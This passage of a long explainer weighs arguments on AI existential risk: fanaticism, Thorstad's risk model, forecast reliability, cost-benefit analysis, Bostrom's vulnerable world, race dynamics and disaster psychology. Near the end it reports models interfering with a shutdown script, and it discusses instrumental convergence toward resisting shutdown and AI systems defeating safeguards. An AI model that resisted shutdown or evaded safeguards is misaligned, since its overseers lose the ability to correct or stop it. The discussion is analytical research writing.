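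Timid theories include those that put a ceiling on how good things can get. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that avoiding fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. One such consequence is that the right choice today can depend on remote events that the choice doesn't affect. With a ceiling on total value, for example, the value of saving a life now would depend on how close the world already was to the ceiling, and therefore on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. But fanaticism is hard to accept too. Harris's *Summary* of Wilkinson's paper describes a donor with £1,500 who can buy nets that will in all likelihood save a life, or fund a project to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but a fanatic may have to fund it.

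Greaves and MacAskill regard the charge of fanaticism, that their argument gives too much weight to tiny chances of enormous benefits, as one of the most plausible ways it might fail. They reply that governments needn't be fanatical to act on it. People sensibly wear a helmet on a 35-mile bicycle ride, when the risk of dying is about one in a million, and $1 billion spent on AI safety might have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. They concede that a single donor's chance would be much smaller.

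AI safety advocates often make the simpler reply that a 10% danger is nothing like the offer in Pascal's mugging. This is true of the danger, but anyone deciding what to do also needs to know how likely their action is to change the outcome. A person can face a 10% risk and have a one in 10 billion chance of affecting it. The comparison therefore fails as an objection to a government policy that might cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and has some force as an objection to telling a small donor to give up doing a nearly certain good. But 100,000 such donors who together give $1 billion have the same chance of success as a billionaire who gives that amount.

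### When high risk makes the future less valuable

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that, surprisingly, making this century safer can matter less when the danger is greater. He lets his opponents count future people in full and use expected value, and asks only how long humanity is likely to last.

Suppose that each century of human life has the value *v* and that the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. Humanity gets the value of this century only if it survives, which has a probability of 1 − *r*. It gets the value of the next century only if it survives both, and so on. The expected value of the future is then

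*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, this comes to 0.8*v*/0.2, or 4*v*, so humanity can expect only about four more centuries. If *r* is 0.1%, it can expect 999.

If someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* without changing later risks, the chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the rest of the future, for a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *f* × *r* × *v*/*r*, which simplifies to *f* × *v*. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even eliminating this century's risk gains only one century's worth, because people face the same risk again in the next.

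Cutting a 20% risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth a thousandth of 5*v*, or 0.005*v*. With 10 billion lives in a century, that is 50 million expected lives. The earlier estimate for the same cut was 100 billion because it assumed humanity would last for 10,000 centuries. If the risk is constant, humanity can expect to last that long only if the risk is about 0.01% a century. So anyone who assumes both a 20% risk and 100 trillion future lives needs some reason to think the danger will pass.

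More optimistic assumptions about progress don't help the argument much. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth, in terms of *v*, the value of the present century. If the cut applies only to this century, it is worth 0.5*v* when the value of each century grows linearly, and 4.5*v* when it grows with the square of the number of centuries. If the cut applies to every future century as well, but value doesn't grow, it is worth five ninths of *v*.

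The "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, does restore the enormous figures. Under this hypothesis, the risk is high now because people have powerful new technologies, but it will become very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Most of the value of a cut then comes from the chance that it saves humanity this century and that humanity also survives the remaining dangerous centuries. The table shows the value of a one-tenth cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% in each dangerous century.

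| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

The argument requires the dangerous period to be short and the later risk to be very low. Thorstad gives the example of someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend and can expect a long life afterwards. That person should spend a great deal on getting through the weekend. If the danger lasted a year, survival would be so unlikely that it would make more sense to enjoy the time left.

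Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall like this. If new technology makes the present dangerous, still newer technology might make the future worse. Sagan and Toby Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds few details of how that would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. He has more respect for a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which richer societies spend more on safety, which lowers the risk. But in that model danger comes from consumption, while people who fear AI and engineered viruses think it comes from technology. Countries may also spend too little on safety because they would rather leave the cost to others.

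He deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every other risk. This may be the best reason an AI safety advocate could give for expecting the danger to pass, though critics are unlikely to find it reassuring.

Much of the argument survives Thorstad's result. Halving a 20% risk is still worth about 5 billion lives on his figures, and the 8 million expected lives among people now alive don't depend on what happens in later centuries. But his result undermines the claim that reducing existential risk is worth thousands of times more than any other way of helping people, at least for those who think the risk will stay high.

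### Whether the probabilities can guide policy

All these calculations start from an estimated probability. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on such estimates. They think that a forecaster has only a few ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that none works for extinction by AI.

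Nobody can estimate the probability of extinction by AI from past cases, as an insurer does with accidents among similar drivers, because nothing similar enough has happened. Kapoor and Narayanan think that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are no guide to whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe either, but they can use physics and the thousands of small impacts they have seen to work out how often a large one will come. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI, so estimates rest on personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the judgements of the more worried AI experts and the less worried superforecasters differed by a factor of at least 100.

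A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very small risks are accurate. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling them apart. Someone could therefore overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000 without anyone noticing. Kapoor and Narayanan also suspect that estimates of AI risk run high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it.

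Their objection is partly about democracy. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and a forecaster's opinion is a poor reason. They recommend policies that would do good even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Kapoor and Narayanan can hardly know that restrictions would increase it. A government that leaves AI alone is also acting on an assumed probability, though it may never state it. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that those who want to limit freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for bans, but it gives little reason to refuse public money for safety research, which limits hardly anybody's freedom.

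Another reader pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk. An asteroid's chance of hitting Earth doesn't depend on what people do until they try to deflect it. But people build AI, and companies make it more controllable as part of making it useful, so there is no obvious "do nothing" case to compare a measure with. A p(doom) is therefore not enough to choose a policy, just as it wasn't for Anna and Ben, who agreed on 10% but not on what a halt would do.

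In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people check who has been right about AI progress and can complement other tools such as scenario planning. This is a good defence of forecasts about the next few years, which Kapoor and Narayanan also accept. A probability of extinction is not a measurement, but it is better than the word "possible" because others can challenge it.

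### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Many advocates say that the risk is several per cent, which would make the more exotic parts of the argument unnecessary. Even a fairly sceptical estimate can be high enough for this. Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* put the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, far below what many in the field believed. If that catastrophe were extinction, reducing the risk by a tenth would save, in expectation, about 13 million people now alive.

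Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, make the case with the method that the US government already uses for road safety. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They count a catastrophe as global if it kills at least 5 billion people, and think the package would cut the chance of one by at least 0.1 points over the decade. The calculation then goes as follows:

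- Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five ninths. A 0.1-point cut in the risk therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
- The US Department of Transportation's lowest figure for the value of saving one life is $7 million, which makes the total $1.27 trillion.
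- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate the government uses, leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test even though the calculation leaves out foreigners and future generations. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. With less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, Shulman and Thornley find that the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

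The cut of 0.1 percentage points is still a judgement. They defend it by imagining many worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and saying that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious figures, though, the package would break even with a cut of about 0.06 points. At most $10 billion of it would go to AI safety and governance, and that part would pay for itself with a cut of about one in 65,000. Kapoor and Narayanan's objections matter less here, because a government needs only to believe that the cut is larger than a very small number.

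Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to the longtermist argument, but they don't want governments to use it. If lost future generations were an overwhelming moral loss, a tiny reduction in the risk would justify almost any sacrifice by people now alive. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents would rebuild civilisation. Voters would never keep such a government in office. They argue that cost-benefit analysis would achieve nearly as much safety without such sacrifices.

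Their calculations don't support every policy that AI safety advocates want. For AI, they cover only research and work on better rules and institutions. Halting AI development for years could cause far greater losses, since people would go without the medicines and other goods that AI might have provided. A halt might still be worth it, but the calculation would have to include those losses.

### How societies treat other rare disasters

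People often pay more than their expected loss to insure against an unlikely disaster. A family with a one in 1,000 chance each year of losing a $300,000 house has an expected loss of $300 a year, but many would pay $500 for insurance because losing the house would ruin them. An insurer can offer this because it has records of past fires and many customers whose houses won't all burn down at once. The reason for caution is even stronger with extinction, but there are no records of past cases and no one would be left to receive a payout, so money is only useful if it is spent on prevention.

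Nuclear meltdowns are too rare to estimate their probability by counting them, so engineers break an accident into smaller failures, such as a pump that stops or a backup generator that doesn't start, and combine the failure rates. Researchers can study some of the steps towards an AI catastrophe in the same way, for example by testing whether a model will leave its test environment or resist being switched off. But they have no complete list of the steps, and an AI, unlike a pump, might understand the safeguards and defeat several at once.

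Nuclear war is a closer comparison, because its likelihood depends on what people decide. There has never been a full-scale nuclear war, so Shulman and Thornley rely on near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis and on expert judgement. They think it would be reckless to put the risk this century below 1%. Governments keep hotlines and sign arms treaties without first agreeing on the probability of war.

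Pandemic planners can learn from past pandemics. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so cutting the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year. Better vaccines and early detection would also help against an engineered virus that could kill billions, so people can agree to fund them without agreeing on how likely such a virus is. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this kind of policy for AI. It works as long as the measures that prevent common harms also prevent the worst harm, and the people most worried about AI doubt that these measures would.

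Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that the chance of an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide hitting Earth in the next hundred years is about one in 150 million, yet NASA had spent $71 million on searching for large asteroids by 2012. Governments seem readier to spend money on a tiny risk that scientists can calculate than on a much larger one that experts argue about. Uncertainty about a danger doesn't make it smaller, though the preference is understandable, because a calculated risk is easier to defend in public.

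### Caution when both choices are dangerous

The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions when nobody can calculate the risk. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. Some critics of the focus on extinction accept the principle for AI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that other harms from AI are as important and more urgent, but it also calls for society to apply the precautionary principle and anticipate risks that haven't yet appeared.

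A stricter version forbids anything that might cause a catastrophe. It gives no guidance when both acting and not acting might cause one. Thorstad gives the example of technology for deflecting asteroids. It could save humanity, but Ord thinks developing it would be a bad idea, because people would probably use it for mining or war and would then be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

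Strict control of AI could also go badly wrong, and at worst it might lead to a tyranny that never ends. Greaves and MacAskill describe how an authoritarian country that built superintelligent AI first might use it to conquer the world. An AI army and police force could prevent any revolt, and before dying the dictator could hand power to an AI with the same goals. This could happen if governments leave AI alone and a ruthless government gets ahead, or if they try to prevent disaster by concentrating AI, and the power to monitor everybody else, in a few hands.

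Suppose that a strict worldwide ban would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 1% to 3%. The ban has positive expected value only if extinction is more than twice as bad as permanent tyranny. Someone who counts only people now alive may well accept the ban, since most people would rather live under a dictator than die. Someone who cares mainly about the next 10,000 centuries has more reason to reject it, because the tyranny would spoil nearly all of them. A consistent longtermist should therefore be especially afraid of control that nobody can undo, although critics often assume that longtermists must favour control whatever harm it does.

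With a serious danger on each side, it makes sense to prefer reversible measures that don't increase one danger while reducing the other. Kapoor and Narayanan want policies that would be worth having even if the risk from AI were negligible, and their reader wanted policies that would also be good enough if it were high. A permanent world authority with secret powers fails the first test, and relying on companies' promises fails the second. Funding safety research and having outsiders test new models would do better on both. Governments could also agree in advance which test results would stop a training run and what it would take to restart it.

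## What the warnings assume about human nature

Limits on AI make sense only if someone or something would do harm without them, and people who warn about AI have been fairly open about whom they fear. Some fear the rare person who would destroy the world given the chance. Others are more afraid of well-meaning people who act alone on a mistaken judgement, or of companies that cut corners because their rivals do. Many also think the public pays too little attention to rare disasters to prevent them, and that a very capable machine would seek power unless its makers found a way to stop it. Critics find this view too dark, and some say the claim about machines really describes the people who build them.

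### A few people who would destroy the world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and he thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck rather than care.

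Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If a government had closed every physics department, bored and curious physicists would have worked out why. After the first few cities burned, the police might have confiscated glass, raided homes and shot people for owning batteries. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but nobody knew that in advance.

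Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, and the world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have the usual range of motives. Most care about money, comfort and status, and a very few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

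He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

| Nickname | What goes wrong | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | A very few people who want it |
| Safe first strike | Striking first pays, as it might if submarines could no longer hide | Governments with ordinary fears |
| Worse global warming | Millions of people gain a little from something that ruins everybody when they all do it | People who want money or convenience |
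| Surprising strangelets | An experiment has a hidden flaw that destroys civilisation | Responsible people who are unlucky |

Only the "easy nukes" scenario depends on anybody wanting mass destruction, and it takes very few such people. If one person in 10 million belonged to this group, which Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", there would be 800 in a world of 8 billion. Bostrom thinks the share is plausibly more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people. A few hundred acting independently would be enough if each destroyed a city.

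Suppose a weapon is so hard to make that only one person in 1,000 has the skill, and that skill is unrelated to the wish to destroy. Among 800 people with that wish, the expected number who also have the skill is 0.8. This is why an AI that could guide an untrained person through making a virus worries people more than a textbook does.

Bostrom thinks improving people's characters wouldn't help much. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, would cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. If there were five weapons that let one person kill a million people, 10 million, 100 million, a billion or everyone, killing 15% of humanity would take 1,200 users of the weakest, 120 of the next, and a dozen or fewer of any of the others. Halving the residual from 800 people to 400 would make no difference with any of the five, because 800 people are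 already too few to kill that many with the weakest weapon and 400 are more than enough with any of the others.

It is hard to find out how many such people there are. Political scientists have a scale called Need for Chaos, based on whether people agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". About 15% of Americans lean towards chaos, according to Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*. But the researchers told PsyPost (2022) that many people with high scores seem to want to rebuild society's institutions without violence.

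Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025), in *Mindset to gain?*, point out that nobody knows whether this talk leads to action. In two experiments, with 2,704 and 3,002 American adults, participants chose between a deal certain to save 2 million of 6 million jobs and a gamble with a one in three chance of saving them all and a two in three chance of saving none. People with a high need for chaos leaned towards the gamble when the choice was described in terms of jobs saved, and towards the certain deal when it was described in terms of jobs lost. Someone who simply wanted destruction would presumably gamble both times.

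Surveys are the wrong tool for finding people who would destroy the world. If one person in a million would do it, a survey of 5,000 people has about a one in 200 chance of including even one of them. History is better evidence. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its 1993 anthrax attack killed nobody because it had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. So people with such motives exist, and the difficulty of making the weapons is much of what has stopped them.

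### Bostrom's remedies and his critics

Bostrom thinks giving up technology altogether would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but thinks this would mostly delay the danger. He argues that a general solution would need two things that no society has ever had. One is preventive policing effective enough to stop any individual or small group from carrying out a plan for mass destruction. The other is global governance that could make any state cooperate when the stakes were high enough.

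He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck and AI software watches the recordings. If the software finds something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the video and may send a drone or the police. The system would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, he writes, a state that refused to monitor its citizens to protect their privacy would be like a failed state that shelters pirates. He also argues that such a system might have to exist before anyone needs it, since a dangerous discovery could be used within hours or days.

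Critics often quote the neck tag without the qualifications around it. Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not judge whether mass surveillance or world government would be good overall, and he says little about their drawbacks because he thinks people already know them. He does mention that despots could crush any rebellion, that people might become bland and guarded, and that a world government in the wrong hands could permanently end political progress. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use the system. He would begin with modest steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories.

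The critics still have a point. Bostrom's argument does give a reason to build machinery that he says would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and the drawbacks he sets aside are the ones that would decide whether to build it. Helen Toner objects to the static, controlled order the machinery would create, and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard would rather trust society at large. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry asked in the title of a 2023 reply whether "existential security" means safeguarding humanity or globalising power. Governments have also killed far more people than lone fanatics have. The Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years, a share above Bostrom's 15% threshold, though in only one country.

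Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, questions the urn metaphor's assumption that inventions arrive at random. Inventions build on one another, so researchers could map which technologies lead to which and find the dangerous ones before anybody reaches them, much as a mechanic who knows how an engine's parts fit together can repair a car without replacing every part. This is a sensible answer, but a detailed map of black balls would also help anyone looking for one, which would put its makers in Szilard's position.

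Ćirković also argues that the apocalyptic residual has no fixed size. If totalitarian governments turn some of their victims into people who want everything destroyed, total surveillance could enlarge the group it is supposed to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but Bostrom treats the number of destroyers as fixed in his calculations, and a government's behaviour could well change it.

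In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023), a scientist who spent most of his life assuming that science is good on balance, takes Bostrom more seriously than most technologists do. He calls the opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that inventions are extremely unlikely to make ruin near-inevitable, even without much policing. He thinks many enthusiasts for technology take this for granted. The assumption was reasonable when even medium-sized destruction was difficult, but the last hundred years have weakened it. He doesn't accept the panopticon as the answer, though, and wonders whether anyone could design surveillance with very strong guarantees of protecting people's freedoms.

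Neither hypothesis can be tested in the ordinary way, because both are about every technology anyone might ever invent. It makes more sense to ask how hard a particular technology is to use, how much damage one person could do with it and how long a defence would take.

### Well-meaning people who act alone

Much of the worry about AI would remain even if everyone meant well. Suppose ten laboratories each have a recipe that would do more harm than good if published. All of them want what is best for the world, but each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one publishes. With twenty laboratories, that chance rises to 88%. In general, if each of *N* people has a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

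Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimates the item's value. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and had not, but his rabbits were enough to overrun much of the country's farmland.

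In the paper's model, each person's estimate of a plan's value is its true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person will wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them does is about 50%. The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. They could share information first, or act only when a plan looks very good, which with four people means one standard deviation above zero under the paper's assumptions. They could also obey existing laws, hold a vote or even let the tallest person decide. Under the principle, people may still believe that the group is wrong as long as they don't act on that belief.

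The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when each person can block something. If ten regulators must all approve a useful medicine, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing it, patients go without it about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about vetoes at the UN Security Council. The argument therefore doesn't support requiring more permissions in general. It favours group decisions over letting the most eager or most nervous person decide.

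*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, raises the obvious objection from history. It lists people who did great good without waiting for the approval of those around them, including Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it isn't clear their principle would have improved history. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials able to leak them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that extra boldness did them good.

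One reader of the post answered the Ellsberg case better by pointing out that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Many of Ellsberg's colleagues had helped to run the war. The model also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If ten laboratories have read the same papers and trust the same experts, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the 65% could fall as low as 10%.

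The argument is strongest when many people can act, they disagree for honest reasons, and nobody can undo the result. Releasing a dangerous virus meets all three conditions, but leaking to a newspaper usually doesn't, because a country can recover from a mistaken leak.

### Decent people in a race

Companies that would all prefer to be careful may still cut corners if they expect their rivals to. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this risk as a contest in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

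The model also includes a number called enmity, *e*, for how much a team dislikes losing. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that gives up a tiny amount of safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*), or complete safety if that is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The table uses *μ* = 1 and also gives the results for teams that know everybody's skill.

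| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | Chance if everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowledge, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to take risks, while a team that knows nothing can only guess. But extra teams can make things safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because the winner is then more likely to be a skilled team with no need to take risks.

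The AI race model by Armstrong and colleagues is useful because none of the developers in it is wicked. Its percentages don't apply to the real world, because the model assumes that precautions slow development, that the first AI decides everything and that no government intervenes. But real companies have behaved much as the model would suggest. The heads of the leading companies have asked for a slowdown that would bind everybody, and no company has stopped alone. Bostrom puts a race for superintelligence in the same class as "safe first strike", since a developer may have to choose between launching an AI too early and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

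Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between rivals and persuading teams to merge. In their model, merging everyone into a single team would be ideal, because a team without rivals has no reason to hurry. But the model does not include the risk that this team would misuse its power, which many critics fear most. Building trust does not have this drawback. The need for trust is also a reason not to describe AI as a contest that one country must win, since that raises enmity.

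### How people judge rare disasters

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 book chapter *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* collects evidence that people are bad at thinking about large catastrophes. In his best-known example, researchers asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group heard that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope neglect. People seem to picture one exhausted, oil-covered bird and choose an amount based on how the picture makes them feel.

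The same thing happens with human lives. In a 1997 study, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people thought it more worthwhile to save 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked members of the public a version of Derek Parfit's question about whether more is lost in going from no deaths to the deaths of 99% of humanity, or from 99% to 100%. Fewer than a quarter chose the step from 99% to 100%. When told that survivors would have an extremely good future, most people chose that step, as Parfit did. So some of the apparent neglect comes from people not thinking about the future unless prompted, and some may reflect a considered view that the deaths are what matters.

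People sometimes care too little about rare disasters, but they often care too much when a disaster is vivid. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more of them died on the roads as a result. In gambling experiments, people tend to give too much weight to a small probability when they are told about it, and too little when they have to learn it from experience, since the rare event usually hasn't happened to them yet.

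An AI takeover is easy to ignore because nobody has lived through one, and easy to overestimate because films have made it vivid. Scope neglect is good evidence that public spending doesn't follow the number of lives at stake, but poor evidence that the public worries too little about AI in particular. People who have spent years imagining the end of the world may themselves be overestimating the danger.

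### Whether the machines' ambition is our own

In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that fears of a power-hungry AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In his view, humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because our ancestors evolved in competition with one another. But being able to work out how to reach a goal is different from wanting any particular thing, and an engineer who builds a clever machine has no reason to add the desire to dominate.

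The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a more political version of the charge in BuzzFeed News in 2017. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that this imaginary AI behaves much like Silicon Valley's own companies, growing without limit, ignoring everyone it hurts and never considering whether its goal makes sense. He thought technology executives were describing unrestrained capitalism when they imagined superintelligence.

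In 2008, before either essay appeared, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to avoid being switched off, to gather resources and to keep its goal from changing. Bostrom later named this instrumental convergence. A robot told to fetch coffee can't do so if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whether or not anyone gave it a survival instinct. This argument answers Pinker's main point because it doesn't assume a drive to dominate. It doesn't assume greed either, so Chiang's comparison with corporations may even support the warnings. Corporations have no feelings, but they still seek money and influence because these are useful for nearly everything else.

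But the argument shows only that power would be useful to a system that pursues a goal single-mindedly over a long time, not that companies are building such systems. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved that, in a large class of simple mathematical environments, the best strategy for most goals keeps options open and avoids being shut down. Turner, one of McLean's interviewees, has since warned against treating the theorem as a prediction about trained AI systems. Training doesn't pick a goal at random and then find the best strategy for it.

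Experimental results have been ambiguous. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that similar behaviour in one of their own models disappeared once they made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. The model had apparently been trying to follow confusing instructions. That is reassuring about its motives, but a very powerful system that resisted shutdown because of a misunderstanding would also be dangerous.

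The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on power-seeking AI while at Open Philanthropy, accepts much of the case for worry. In his 2024 essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, he examines the attitude behind that worry. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a distrust of nature, and of intelligence on its own, that he finds especially in Yudkowsky. Someone with this attitude doesn't expect the universe to look after anybody, or a mind to become kind because it has become clever. If we can trust nothing outside us, it is natural to want as much control as possible.

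Carlsmith thinks there is a good deal of truth in this. He cites Timothy Treadwell, who lived among wild bears in Alaska and loved them until one killed and ate him. But he also wants people to approach a new kind of mind with some gentleness, partly because AI systems might have interests that matter. The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who fear AI of prejudice against descendants who are merely different. Carlsmith answers that they mainly fear being killed, which is reasonable to fear from anyone.

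Carlsmith's most awkward question is whether the case for distrusting AI also applies to people. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so a powerful AI whose goals were slightly wrong could create a future worth nothing. If so, it is hard to see why a human with slightly different values and the same power would do much better. People who want to put the future in the right hands have to explain why this argument doesn't apply to them. Carlsmith finds no obvious point at which the distrust should stop, since it could extend to one's neighbours and even to one's own future self. He concludes that people should value tolerance, fair rules and a balance of power as well as control.

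### What people do in real disasters

Sociologists have found that ordinary people behave better in disasters than their reputation suggests. Enrico Quarantelli, who began interviewing survivors in the 1950s, concluded that mass panic is rare. After earthquakes and floods, neighbours usually do much of the early rescue work. The psychologist John Drury and colleagues studied the 2005 London transport bombings and found far more accounts of survivors helping strangers than behaving selfishly, even though many thought they were about to die.

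Officials sometimes behave worse. In a 2008 article called *Elites and Panic*, the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that people in authority fear public panic, can cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. Rebecca Solnit popularized this idea, often called elite panic, in a 2009 book. The standard example is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Journalists and officials repeated stories of mass murder in the shelters that turned out to be almost entirely false. The mayor ordered about 1,500 police officers to leave search and rescue and deal with looting. Six days after the storm, police shot six unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge, killing two.

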